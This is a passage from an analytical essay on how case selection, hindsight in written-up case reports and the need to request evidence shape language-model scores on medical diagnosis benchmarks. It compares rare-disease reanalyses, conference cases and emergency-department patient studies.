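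The marking behind the 50 was also generous, because it counted answers in the right broad category of disease. CaBot named the specific diagnosis or gene for 46 patients, and its first choice was correct for 35. Among the 26 patients with a confirmed diagnosis, it named the specific one for 13. Some letters already mentioned the eventual diagnosis, presumably because the referring doctor had considered it. In 26 letters that didn't mention it, CaBot named the specific diagnosis for eight (31%).

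Many patients in this group probably had records that pointed toward an answer. Specialists could suggest a diagnosis from the records alone for 46 of the 72, whereas clinical review had produced the diagnosis for only five of Vanderbilt's 90. The difference is large, though the two kinds of review may not have been the same. CaBot also did better on the 46 suggested diagnoses (72% specific) than on the 26 confirmed ones (50%). We would expect this if patients were among the 46 because an expert could guess the answer from the file, since CaBot had to do the same.

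Neither study included patients for whom no one had any answer, but a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026 did. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes how researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI ran the model o3 Deep Research on 376 cases that specialists had already analyzed without success. The model proposed explanations, experts reviewed them, and further testing led to 18 diagnoses, or 4.8% of the cases. Someone elsewhere had already made seven of these diagnoses, but they were missing from the team's records. Excluding them leaves 11 diagnoses, or 2.9%.

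| | Vanderbilt patients | Referral letters | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 90, all eventually diagnosed | 72: 26 diagnosed, 46 with a suggested diagnosis | 376, all unsolved in the team's records |
| System | GPT-4o alone | GPT-5.4 with literature search and example discussions | o3 Deep Research |
| Input | Standard intake summary | Letter from the referring clinician | Coded symptoms and a filtered table of genetic variants |
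| What counted | Exact diagnosis anywhere in the list | Right broad category of disease | Diagnosis confirmed by a clinical laboratory |
| Result | 13.3% | 69.4% | 4.8% |

The studies differ in every row above the last, and GPT-5.4 is a much newer model than GPT-4o, so the last row doesn't measure how much the filter matters. The nearest equivalent for CaBot is the 64% of patients for whom it named the specific diagnosis, but even with that figure, the systems, letters and patients are different.

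A fairer comparison comes from within the reanalysis, because the team first tried its workflow on solved cases. The workflow recovered the known gene and variant in both runs for 48 of 51 patients with various rare conditions. In a separate set of people with neuromuscular disease, it found the diagnosis in both runs for 45 of 57, or 79%. Among unsolved neuromuscular cases, it led to a diagnosis in 4 of 61, or 6.6%. The model was the same for both neuromuscular groups, and the only obvious difference between them was whether someone had already found the answer.

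But 79% and 6.6% measure different things. The yield on unsolved cases is the share of patients with a findable answer, multiplied by the share of those answers that the system finds. A yield of 6.6% could come from a system that finds 79% of the answers when about 8% of patients have one, or from a system that finds 10% of the answers when two-thirds of patients have one. We can't tell from the study which is true. The workflow also had an advantage on the solved cases, because the team used them to improve its prompts.

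The Tübingen researchers have some evidence for the first explanation. They used one part of aiDIVA to pick the 500 most promising of 4,877 patients who had remained unsolved since 2020 or earlier, and had an expert read those cases. The expert found diagnoses for 45, or about 1% of the total. The researchers then checked how a version of aiDIVA without access to databases of known disease variants ranked those 45 answers. It placed 76% of them in its top three, compared with about 84% for patients whom the hospital had recently diagnosed routinely. With 45 cases, that difference could be due to chance, and the top-ten rate did not drop (91% against 90%). The program was therefore almost as good at finding the answer in old cases that had one, which suggests that unsolved patients lower the yield mainly because so many have no answer that can be found with current knowledge. The evidence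 is weakened, however, by the fact that another part of aiDIVA had picked the cases the expert read.

Whether a case is solvable also changes with time. Kyra, one of the four neuromuscular patients in the *NEJM AI* study, first showed muscle weakness at nine and was diagnosed at 27. A benchmark built a few years before her diagnosis would have left her out, and one built now could include her. That change does not measure how hard her case was for the doctors who saw her between those ages.

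### Solved cases can still be hard

Selecting only solved cases doesn't guarantee a high score. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, by Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, pooled 15 studies in March 2026 and found that systems ranked the right diagnosis first in an average of 43.3% of cases (top-1 accuracy). The figure was 52.0% on RareBench, a collection from several public sources, and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store.

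Both collections contain diagnosed patients. Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, explain that curators build the Phenopacket Store by hand from published case reports, converting each patient's symptoms into standard terms. The researchers took 4,917 patients from 706 publications. Although these cases had been selected through diagnosis, publication and curation, GPT-4o ranked the right disease first in only 19.9% of them. In Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, language models also did worse than older rare-disease software.

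One likely reason for the 30-point gap between the two collections is that they contain different diseases. Nguyen and colleagues matched the diseases to Orphanet, a European database, and found that 52.8% of those in the Phenopacket Store are ultra-rare, meaning they affect fewer than one person in a million, compared with 29.3% in RareBench. Across the benchmarks they examined, the accuracy of language models without extra tools fell by 5.8 points for every 10-point rise in the share of ultra-rare diseases. At that rate, the difference in this share would account for about 14 of the 30 points.

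Part of the remaining gap arises because the two Phenopacket Store results in the pool are for models used alone, while the RareBench average includes systems with search tools or multiple agents. The best models used alone scored 32% to 46% on RareBench and 20% to 24% on the Phenopacket Store. The midpoints of these ranges are about 17 points apart, so disease mix could explain most of the difference between similar systems.

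That estimate is rough. The trend comes from a handful of benchmarks, including the two we are trying to explain, and it accounts for 55% of the variation between them. The researchers looked for it only after their planned comparisons failed to explain the differences, and they could match just 49% of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store. MAC Medline, a set of case reports, is a clear exception to the trend. It has almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases as RareBench (30.1%), but models working alone scored only 16% to 20% on it. It has one patient for each disease and uses reports published after 2022, so models may have had less chance to see the cases, or others like them, in training.

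DeepRare, a system that combines several AI agents, ranked the correct disease first in 73% of cases in RAMEDIS, a curated set of 624 cases that scientists had uploaded. The same system did so in 29% of cases in MIMIC-IV-Rare, which comes from hospital records. RAMEDIS covers only 74 diseases, about 5% of them ultra-rare, while the hospital set covers 355.

A crude test suggests that rarity doesn't fully explain this gap. On LIRICAL, another set of published cases, about 45% of the diseases are ultra-rare, and DeepRare scored 56%. Its score was 17 points lower than on RAMEDIS, and the ultra-rare share was 40 points higher. If the score kept falling at that rate, DeepRare would still get about 33% on a set made up entirely of ultra-rare diseases. It scored only 29% on hospital records, so something else probably contributes, such as the greater variety of diseases or the condition of the records.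 However, an extrapolation from two datasets isn't enough to establish this.

Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *MIMIC-RD* how different hospital records are. They sampled 1,000 patients from the same hospital database, searched the notes for rare diseases, and had four medical students check the results. This left 145 patients with an average of 128 recorded findings each, compared with 14 for the Phenopacket Store patients. Most of the hospital findings may have nothing to do with the rare disease. The best of five open models, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked a correct disease first for 19% of the hospital patients.

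That is almost the same as GPT-4o's score on the much tidier Phenopacket Store. The models and diseases differ, so the match could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to assume that hospital cases always produce lower scores than published ones. The 145 patients had also been filtered for solvability, because patients were included only if a doctor had named the rare disease in their notes. Most of the systems in these comparisons are from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably do better on all of the collections, so the differences between collections are more informative here than the scores themselves.

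### What to score when there is no answer

Evaluators can reasonably reply that they leave out unsolved cases because there is no fair way to grade them. Unlike a proposed proof of an open mathematical problem, a proposed diagnosis can't be checked without testing the patient, who may have died or moved away. Grading the model against a doctor's best guess could penalize a correct answer if the guess is wrong, or reward a wrong answer if the doctor and the model make the same mistake. The 46 suggested diagnoses in the CaBot study have this weakness.

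The reply is correct about top-1 accuracy, but an evaluator can also score whether the system holds back when the evidence is insufficient. MedEVM tests this with solved cases by revealing the findings one at a time. After each finding, the model must either wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. A case has 25.6 findings on average, and the right answer becomes certain at about the 21st. A small model, Qwen3-8B, committed too early in 99.1% of cases. When the researchers blocked early answers until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy on the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 points across nine models.

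Every MedEVM case does eventually have an answer, however, and a model that never commits to one gets no credit. This has a large effect on the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 left 59.8% of cases unanswered and scored 34.2%, while Kimi-K2.6 left 5.3% unanswered and scored 60.2%. On the cases each model answered, Opus was right about 85% of the time and Kimi about 64%, though the cases Opus chose to answer may have been easier. Not answering was a mistake in this test because the evidence was complete by the end, but the same caution could be an advantage with patients who have no findable diagnosis. An evaluator could test this by ending some cases before the evidence is sufficient and giving credit for declining to answer. The test would also need solvable cases, since a system that always declined would otherwise get full marks.

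Some studies exclude abstentions from their results. In the Phenopacket Store experiment, Chimirri and colleagues counted replies without a usable list of diagnoses separately and left them out of the percentages. With English prompts, GPT-4o gave one such reply in 4,917 cases, although its list lacked the right disease in more than two-thirds of the cases. With Japanese prompts, it gave 247 such replies. Counting those as failures would lower its Japanese top-1 score from 16.9% to 16.1%. The prompt told the model that the patient had a genetic disease and asked for a ranked list, so it isn't surprising that GPT-4o almost always gave one in English. The experiment therefore offers little evidence about what GPT-4o would do if it were free to abstain.

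A benchmark can also score whether a system proposes a useful next test, which is often what a doctor with an undiagnosed patient needs most. Buckley and colleagues include such a task in their benchmark of case conferences. A testing plan gets two points if it matches or includes everything the hospital did, one if it differs but would have helped to find the diagnosis, and none if it wouldn't have helped. A language model scored the plans and agreed with physicians 84% of the time. Under this rule, a system could get two points by ordering every test available. The scoring also relies on knowing the final diagnosis. For an unsolved patient, specialists would have to judge whether the test could separate the leading possibilities at an acceptable cost and risk, and they would sometimes disagree. Shyr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recommend next steps for each diagnosis it suggested, but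 the scores they reported were for the diagnoses.

Finally, an evaluator can count how much expert work each new diagnosis takes. In Tübingen, an expert read 500 files to find 45 diagnoses, or about 11 files for each. An evaluator can calculate this figure without knowing the answers in advance, and a hospital could use it to decide whether a reanalysis is worth doing. The *NEJM AI* study has no equivalent figure. OpenAI states that the researchers didn't measure the workload from false positives or the clinicians' effort, so we don't know how many wrong leads the experts had to rule out to reach 18 diagnoses.

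## Cases written up after the answer was known

Before a solved case can enter a benchmark, someone has to write it up, usually after learning the diagnosis. The author can then keep the findings that turned out to matter, drop the others and put what remains in a sensible order. *Narrative completeness* is the degree to which a case text already holds the relevant facts, in order, with the irrelevant ones removed. (The same thing happens to a bug report that a programmer rewrites after the fix.)

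Suppose that an emergency department produces this chart for an invented patient:

> Woman, 44. Dizzy, "tired for ages", left knee pain. Blood pressure 98/60, pulse 96. Takes sertraline, and ibuprofen for the knee. Nearly fainted in a shop. Sleeping badly, new job, eating less. Looks well, tanned. Knee X-ray normal. Trace of white cells in urine. Sodium 131 (low). Potassium 5.4 (high), but sample damaged. Better after a liter of fluid. Sent home, family doctor to repeat blood tests.

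A week later she collapses, and a second hospital diagnoses Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little of the hormones that regulate salt and blood pressure. The case report begins like this:

> For four months, a 44-year-old woman had felt tired and become light-headed when she stood up. She had lost 7 kg and craved salty food. Her skin had darkened, even in the creases of her palms, although she had avoided the sun. Her blood pressure was 96/60 lying down and 74/48 standing. Her sodium was 129 and her potassium 5.6, and both had been abnormal a week earlier.

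Readers of the case report don't have to choose what to ask, choose tests, discard irrelevant details or establish that there is something to find. Someone has already asked the patient about weight and salt, which she didn't bring up herself, and thought to measure her blood pressure again while she stood. The report omits the details about her knee, urine and new job. It also omits the sertraline, an antidepressant that can also lower sodium and gave the first doctor a plausible reason to stop looking. Readers also know that some disease explains the findings, because journals rarely publish cases of tiredness that resolved with rest.

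Researchers have tried taking some of this help away to see how far scores fall, though seldom one kind at a time.

### Texts from before and after the diagnosis

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave language models different accounts of the same 1,053 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital. One account contained only the triage nurse's record and the patient's earlier medical history. Another was a short summary of the kind benchmark builders use, which a language model had written from the hospital's records. The last was the history section of the discharge summary, which doctors complete at the end of a stay. The models were Phi-4 and three sizes of Qwen2.5, all small open models from 2024, and they had to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

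| Text | Average accuracy | With diagnostic terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Triage record and earlier history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Diagnostic accuracy was 14 to 20 points higher with the later texts. When the researchers repeated the test on 1,091 other patients from the same hospital, the gaps were 11 and 18 points. Prose style accounts for little of this, since rewriting the triage record as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. The gaps also remained after diagnostic terms were deleted, and Zhu and colleagues had already discarded summaries that gave away the answer. In a separate text classifier, the most useful words were often symptoms and synonyms that a list of disease names would miss, such as "melena", the medical word for black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut.

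Published case reports don't seem to reveal the answer much through shared vocabulary. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, warn that authors who know the diagnosis may use words that foreshadow it. They cut off 392 reports before the diagnosis and checked how many of the words in a proposed diagnosis also appeared in the remaining text. A randomly chosen correct proposal had more overlap than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 57% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. Looking for the exact name of the diagnosis didn't help tell correct proposals from incorrect ones at all. If authors do give the answer away, they probably do it mostly through the findings they choose to include.

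Hindsight probably explains a good deal less than the whole gap in the Boston data. The hospital database has no notes from the emergency doctor's first interview, so the triage version leaves out things the patient would have said on arrival if asked. For example, a doctor would normally ask someone with stomach pain about black stools, and writing down the reply isn't hindsight. The triage version contained so little information that models did no better with it than with the patient's sex and main complaint alone (25.2%).

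The difference shrank when models could order tests. Six AI agents read one of the three texts, then could request up to eight examinations and receive the real results. They still scored 7 points higher with the summary and 12.5 points higher with the discharge history than with the earliest text. The ranking of the agents hardly changed. This suggests that hindsight in a text distorts absolute scores more than it distorts comparisons between models, at least for these six.

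### When the model must ask for the evidence

The best-known experiment on information gathering is now mostly of historical interest. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used 2,400 real cases of emergency patients with abdominal pain caused by appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall). In one version of the test, the model received the history, physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports together. In the other, it received only the history and had to request the rest. Three models built on Llama 2, which came out in 2023, scored 11 to 13 points lower when they had to request information. They often gave a diagnosis without requesting a scan, and they frequently misclassified laboratory values as high, low or normal even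 when given the reference range.

Somewhat newer models had the same difficulty. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, May 2026) reported results for 15 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 468 cases from exams, published reports and hospital data. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.75 points when the models had to ask for information, with one request per turn for up to ten turns. A model could get the whole written history with a single request, so much of the loss probably came from choosing tests badly or stopping too soon. Some of the loss may be an artifact, because the simulated patient could deny having a symptom that the original author had left out of the case text.

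Hager's research group in Munich has since built a larger test. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) ran 2026 models on the original cases with all the information provided, and on 10,000 new cases where the models had to request it.

| Study | Model | All information given | Model must ask | Same cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hager and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% | Yes |
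| Hager and colleagues | WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% | Yes |
| Zhan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.2% | 49.4% | Yes |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 59.4% | 48.3% | Yes |
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.7% | 87.9% | No |
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Qwen3.6 35B | 90.4% | 83.6% | No |
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Qwen3.5 2B | 82.0% | 51.3% | No |

We can't read the last three rows as drops, because the new cases cover 19 conditions instead of four and the models received a list of the 19 names. But the scores do limit how much accuracy a model could have lost by having to ask for its own evidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 87.9% of the new cases right this way. It could have scored at most 100% with all the information, so it lost at most 12.1 points. The same reasoning allows a loss of up to 54 points for Llama 2 Chat on the old cases. Information gathering is therefore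 a much smaller problem for good recent models on this kind of case, though the tiny Qwen3.5 2B still seems to be bad at it.

Models still get some help in the new benchmark. The agents could read the history from the discharge summary, and in most cases they opened the patient record straight away. Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge that discharge summaries may leave out distracting observations and other diagnoses that doctors considered at the time. They also kept only admissions with enough recorded evidence, so the result of a test needed for the diagnosis was usually available if the model asked for it, whereas in an ordinary hospital nobody has ordered that test yet.

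Good test selection is also hard to define. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), four AI systems requested between 36% and 50% of the blood tests that doctors had ordered for 546 real admissions. But doctors order many tests by routine, so a system that skips half of what they ordered may be careless or may be avoiding unnecessary tests. When Schwethelm and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite more room to reason, the share of pancreatitis cases in which it obtained every relevant category of blood test fell from 79% to 47%, but its overall accuracy rose from 82% to 84%.

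### The conference cases, one finding at a time

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft applied the same idea to the *New England Journal* conferences, converting 304 of them into a test called SDBench. The solver starts with a short summary and asks questions or orders tests, each of which has a price. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case and reveals findings on request. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, diagnosed about 79% of the cases correctly on its own. A Microsoft system that had o3 play a panel of doctors reached 85.5% at its most expensive setting. A group of practicing doctors, who couldn't use search engines or consult colleagues, averaged 20%.

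These results count against the idea that AI does well on conference cases only because the text comes ready-made, since a strong model could work through very hard cases with much of the text hidden. But the gatekeeper brings back some hindsight. Zhu and colleagues explain that it has the final diagnosis and invents a result that fits the case if the solver orders a test the hospital never did. Real patients often have some normal results that would be abnormal in a textbook case of their disease.

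Zhu and colleagues tested this type of gatekeeper using smaller open models. Telling the gatekeeper the diagnosis made almost no difference to how strongly its invented blood results pointed to the right disease, and the invented results were less informative than real ones. Yet in 175 cases of diseases that doctors usually identify from blood tests, one agent included the right diagnosis in its top five 8 percentage points more often with invented results than with real ones. A possible reason is that the gatekeeper turned 61% of the unexpectedly normal results into the typical abnormal ones. The researchers chose these 175 cases after the main test had found nothing, so the 8-point difference is only a hint. They didn't test Microsoft's gatekeeper, which used a stronger model.

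Another way to withhold information is to reveal a case in fixed stages and ask a question at each. Rao and colleagues did this with 21 models and 29 vignettes in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. According to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), the models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but poorer at differential diagnosis. A model has the test results before it names the final diagnosis, but a useful differential has to come earlier, when it can still guide the choice of tests. A benchmark that scores only the last step would miss this weakness. The two scores aren't quite comparable, however, because a differential has several right answers and a final diagnosis usually has one.

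Scores are far lower when a staged test also covers treatment. *ClinEnv* (2026) follows real hospital admissions and requires the model to commit to diagnoses, medications and procedures as each case unfolds. GPT-5.4 had the highest outcome score, 0.306 out of 1, but its score fell to 0.235 on admissions with at least three decision stages. Those patients probably had more complicated illnesses, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the number of stages.

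### Case reports can be the messy condition

In Zhan and colleagues' benchmark, the models averaged above 50% on cases from medical exams and below 35% on published case reports when they had to ask for information. The researchers treat the case reports as the realistic, noisy material, with long timelines, repeat visits and irrelevant family history. But the reports are tidy compared with our invented chart, because an author who knew the answer wrote each one and a language model then sorted it into six labeled sections for the benchmark.

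An exam question usually omits almost everything irrelevant to the answer. A case report keeps more irrelevant detail, and an emergency-department chart keeps even more, while often lacking the fact that would determine the answer. "Messy" is therefore relative, and a finding that models do worse on messy cases means little until we know what those cases were compared with.

Untidiness may not be the main reason for the gap, because case reports favor unusual diseases and models have probably seen many questions like the exam ones in training. Zhan and colleagues break down the results by source only for the version in which models had to ask for information. If the gap was just as large when models were given all the information, having to ask did not contribute to it.

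### Noise, emphasis and the person telling the story

Part of writing a case report is leaving information out, and this alone helped older models a lot. Hager and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat identified pancreatitis 21.6 percentage points more often when it was given only the history and laboratory results than when it was given everything. Changing the order of the same information moved its accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. A doctor could exploit this only by knowing which test mattered before asking the model, as someone writing a case report does. The 2026 models score between 82% and 90% on these cases with all the information included, so these effects can't be lowering their scores nearly as much.

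An author also decides what to emphasize, and a patient may emphasize misleading details. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) turned 1,273 exam questions into conversations with a simulated patient, played by GPT-4o mini. In the ordinary version, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong answers and played up whatever supported it, without leaving out the facts against it. Six models, all versions available in 2024, each held three rounds of conversation and then chose an answer.

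Conversation alone did little to lower scores. In the ordinary version they were within 6 points of those on the written question, probably because the patient began by giving the model a detailed account. With the biased patient, GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 72.8% to 65.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 64% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The reasoning model o1-mini, also from 2024, fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%. The patients were unusually stubborn, and Zuo and colleagues say the experiment may overstate the effect of ordinary misconceptions.

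In the same study, the researchers let each of the six models interview the biased patient and then gave the transcript to o1-mini for the final answer. With these transcripts, o1-mini scored between 64% and 76%, compared with 85% when it interviewed the patient itself. The cases and the model giving the final answer were the same, so the difference depended on which model had conducted the interview. The transcripts included the interviewing model's own comments, and some of these may have misled o1-mini too.

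Even more of the case information can be lost when real people consult a model. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenario text directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

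That gap of 60 points is the largest in this section, but only part of it comes from narrative completeness. Some participants left out important details when they typed their questions. Others didn't adopt a correct suggestion from the model, a problem that no case text could reveal. The participants were also acting out a scenario they had just read, and someone with real chest pain might describe it better or worse. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, also note that AI help may not improve lay users' decisions even if the model does well alone.

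Almost all of these experiments still reveal that there is something to find. All of Hager's patients had one of four diseases, and the exam questions always included a right answer among the options. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) included one exception among its 106 psychiatric teaching vignettes, a person with no disorder. All four models, which dated from 2025, diagnosed at least one disorder anyway. But the instructions said that the patient had "one or more" diagnoses, so the models may only have been following them. One vignette with a misleading prompt is very weak evidence that models overdiagnose healthy people.

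### Doctors also do worse without a summary

Doctors would presumably make more mistakes too if they had to work from a thin triage note or could order only one test at a time. Some of the loss in these experiments therefore comes from the difficulty of the task, not from a defect of AI. Llama 2 Chat lost 13.3 points when it had to gather its own evidence. If doctors would have lost 10 points on the same patients, only 3.3 points of the model's loss would be specific to it.

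No one measured how much doctors' accuracy drops when they work through a case step by step instead of seeing all the information at once. Hager and colleagues tested four doctors on 80 patients, only with all the information provided, and the doctors scored roughly 88% to 93%. Microsoft tested doctors only on the step-by-step version, where they scored 20%. That is close to the 24% that physicians with internet access scored on full conference texts, but scores this low leave little room for a drop.

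The objection matters more for some claims than for others. A hospital that wants to know how often the model will be right should count the whole 13.3-point loss, because the model's errors affect patients whether or not a doctor would also have struggled. If the hospital is deciding whether the model should replace a doctor at the task, only the difference between the model's loss and doctors' loss counts. The missing human results could favor either the model or doctors.

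In practice, the model may also receive a summary. If a doctor has finished the work-up and wants a second opinion, the model's input will look more like a case report than a triage note, and raw charts would be too harsh a test. But this doctor doesn't yet know the answer and may have summarized the case around the wrong diagnosis.

Lopez and colleagues tested 21 configurations of recent and older models on 61 *New England Journal* cases. They added a doctor's reasoning to each case and told the model to do its own analysis. When the doctor's list of possible diagnoses included the right one, the models included it 20.4 points more often on average than they did alone, partly because they could copy it. When the doctor's list left it out, they included it 5.4 points less often than they did alone. In that condition, GPT-4o's rate fell by almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's was essentially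 unchanged. The models still had all the published facts of each case, so these results don't show what happens when a mistaken doctor also decides which findings to write down.

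## The same models on conference cases and on unselected patients

The most direct way to see how case selection affects a score is to test one model on both published cases and patients whom no editor chose. Brodeur and colleagues came close to this in *Science* in April 2026. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview on case conferences and its full release, o1, on emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

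### Scores on the conference cases

Models have improved quickly on clinicopathological conferences (CPCs). In 2023, Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman tested GPT-4 on 70 CPCs. It ranked the right diagnosis first in 39% of cases and included it somewhere in its list in 64%. A year later, o1-preview included the right diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 cases and ranked it first in 52%. On the 377 CPCs that Buckley and colleagues used, OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% and in its top ten in 84%. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked it in the top ten in 78%, and the open model Llama 3.1 405B did so in 58%.

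The usual human baseline comes from 20 physicians, who scored 24% and 45% on 302 earlier conference cases. The case sets overlap only partly, so small differences between these figures mean little. But o3's lead of nearly 40 points is too large for the choice of conferences to explain.

### 76 patients from one emergency department

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the *Science* study, describes how the researchers chose the emergency patients. They drew 80 at random from those who arrived during a two-week period and were then admitted to the hospital's general medical service or medical intensive care unit. They couldn't retrieve one patient's data, leaving 79, and the journal version has 76. Going from 79 patients to 76 raised every score by one to three points, which gives a sense of how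 small the sample is.

These patients were a random sample of those the hospital admitted to one service, and nobody picked them for their teaching value. The sample excluded patients admitted to other services, such as surgery, and everyone the hospital sent home, including people who leave with a vague diagnosis like "chest discomfort". Admitted patients are more likely to end up with a specific diagnosis than those sent home.

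The researchers copied text from each patient's record, without cleaning it up, at three points: triage, the emergency physician's evaluation, and admission to the ward or intensive care. At each point, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other internists determined the final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits, and scored the lists on the Bond scale. The published percentages are the shares of lists that scored 5 (the exact diagnosis) or 4 (something very close).

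| Decision point | What the record added | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Main complaint, nurse's note, vital signs | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | History, examination, laboratory and imaging reports | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | Admitting team's history, examination, assessment and plan | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 scored higher than both physicians at all three stages, but the differences were statistically significant only at the first two. By admission, o1 had an exact or very close diagnosis for 62 patients and Physician 1 had one for 60. From triage to admission, o1's lead was 12, 11 and 3 percentage points over Physician 1, and 17, 20 and 12 over Physician 2. Brodeur and colleagues describe the lead as widest at triage, which is true only against Physician 1. Against both physicians, the lead held through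 the first two stages and then narrowed.

The markers weren't supposed to know who had written each list. Software extracted the disease names, a language model spelled out the abbreviations, and every list had the same plain format. An emergency physician compared 100 converted lists with the originals and found one error. One marker said they couldn't tell the source of 83.6% of the lists, and the other said the same of 94.4%.

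When the first marker did guess a list's source, however, the guess was nearly always right. That marker identified the source correctly for 15.2% of the lists and incorrectly for only about 1%, so the blinding failed for roughly one list in seven. This probably had little effect on the results, because the second marker rarely recognized a list and the two had to agree on a final score.

A more serious complication is that the records contained other people's opinions about the diagnosis. The triage record included a presumptive diagnosis, the emergency physician's note explained the reasoning behind decisions, and the admission note gave the admitting team's assessment. By admission, the model and the two physicians could often have scored well by agreeing with the patient's own doctors. The text of a CPC doesn't offer this help because it stops before the discussant gives an opinion.

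### Comparing the same kind of score

The preview version of o1 listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of CPCs, and o1 scored 81.6% on patients at admission. These scores don't establish that o1 did as well on patients as on conference cases, because the first counts only exact diagnoses and the second also counts very close ones. On the same 70 CPCs, GPT-4 scored 64% by the stricter rule and 72.9% by the looser one.

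Under the looser rule, o1-preview scored 88.6% on those 70 cases. We can compare that score with o1's scores on the emergency cases and calculate a rough 95% interval for each difference.

| Emergency decision point | o1's score | Drop from 88.6% on CPCs | Rough 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 21.5 points | 9 to 34 |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 16.2 points | 4 to 29 |
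| Admission | 81.6% | 7.0 points | −5 to 19 |

The score fell most when the model had the least information, and by the time of hospital admission the drop was small enough to be due to chance. The same two internists marked both sets of cases, so differences in strictness between markers can't explain the result.

The intervals account only for chance, and the two tests also differed in other ways. The model could list any number of diagnoses for a CPC but only five for an emergency patient, which would lower the emergency scores. Contamination may have raised the CPC score, since all 70 cases appeared before o1-preview's training data ended, although the model didn't do significantly worse on later cases. On the other hand, o1 was probably somewhat better than o1-preview, and the opinions in the hospital notes should have helped it, which would raise the emergency scores. Because of these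 opposing effects, we can conclude little from the 7-point drop at admission. They are less likely to account for the 21-point drop at triage, most of which probably reflects how little a triage record contains.

### Does the lead over doctors shrink too?

On the conferences, models score far higher than physicians. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, which contains a letter to *Science* about the study, gives o1-preview a top-ten score of 81.2% on 101 of the 302 conferences in the physicians' set. The physicians scored 45% on all 302, which is 36 points lower. On the emergency patients, o1 had a smaller lead over the average of the two physicians it was compared with, at about 14 points at triage, 15 after the emergency evaluation and 7 at admission.

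The model's lead over the physicians also shrinks from the conference cases to the emergency patients when we compare odds. Its odds of listing the right diagnosis were about five times the physicians' on the conference cases, and between 1.5 and 2 times theirs on the emergency patients. Comparing odds avoids a problem with percentage points, which can be misleading when scores are near 100% because there is less room for a lead.

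A second study of hospital records found a lead of similar size. According to a summary in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), Ferber and colleagues compared a system built on GPT-4o and o1-preview with ten physicians on 311 emergency cases. The system diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for the physicians. The task had only eight possible diagnoses, which made it much easier than listing possible causes for any patient who arrives.

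This resembles the invented hospital, where the doctors did worse than the model on the teaching collection but matched it on ordinary patients. The real physicians scored 45% on the conference cases and between 50% and 79% on the emergency patients. Most doctors have seen many cases of pneumonia and heart failure, and a model's knowledge of rare diseases gives it less of an advantage in diagnosing these common conditions.

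The comparison has several weaknesses, though. The conference baseline comes from 20 physicians who could search the internet, while the emergency baseline comes from two who worked only from the text. Those two physicians' scores differed by 5 to 9 points, so a different pair could have doubled the model's lead at admission or removed it. The scoring also differed, because the conference cases required the exact diagnosis in a list of ten, whereas a close diagnosis in a list of five was enough for the emergency cases.

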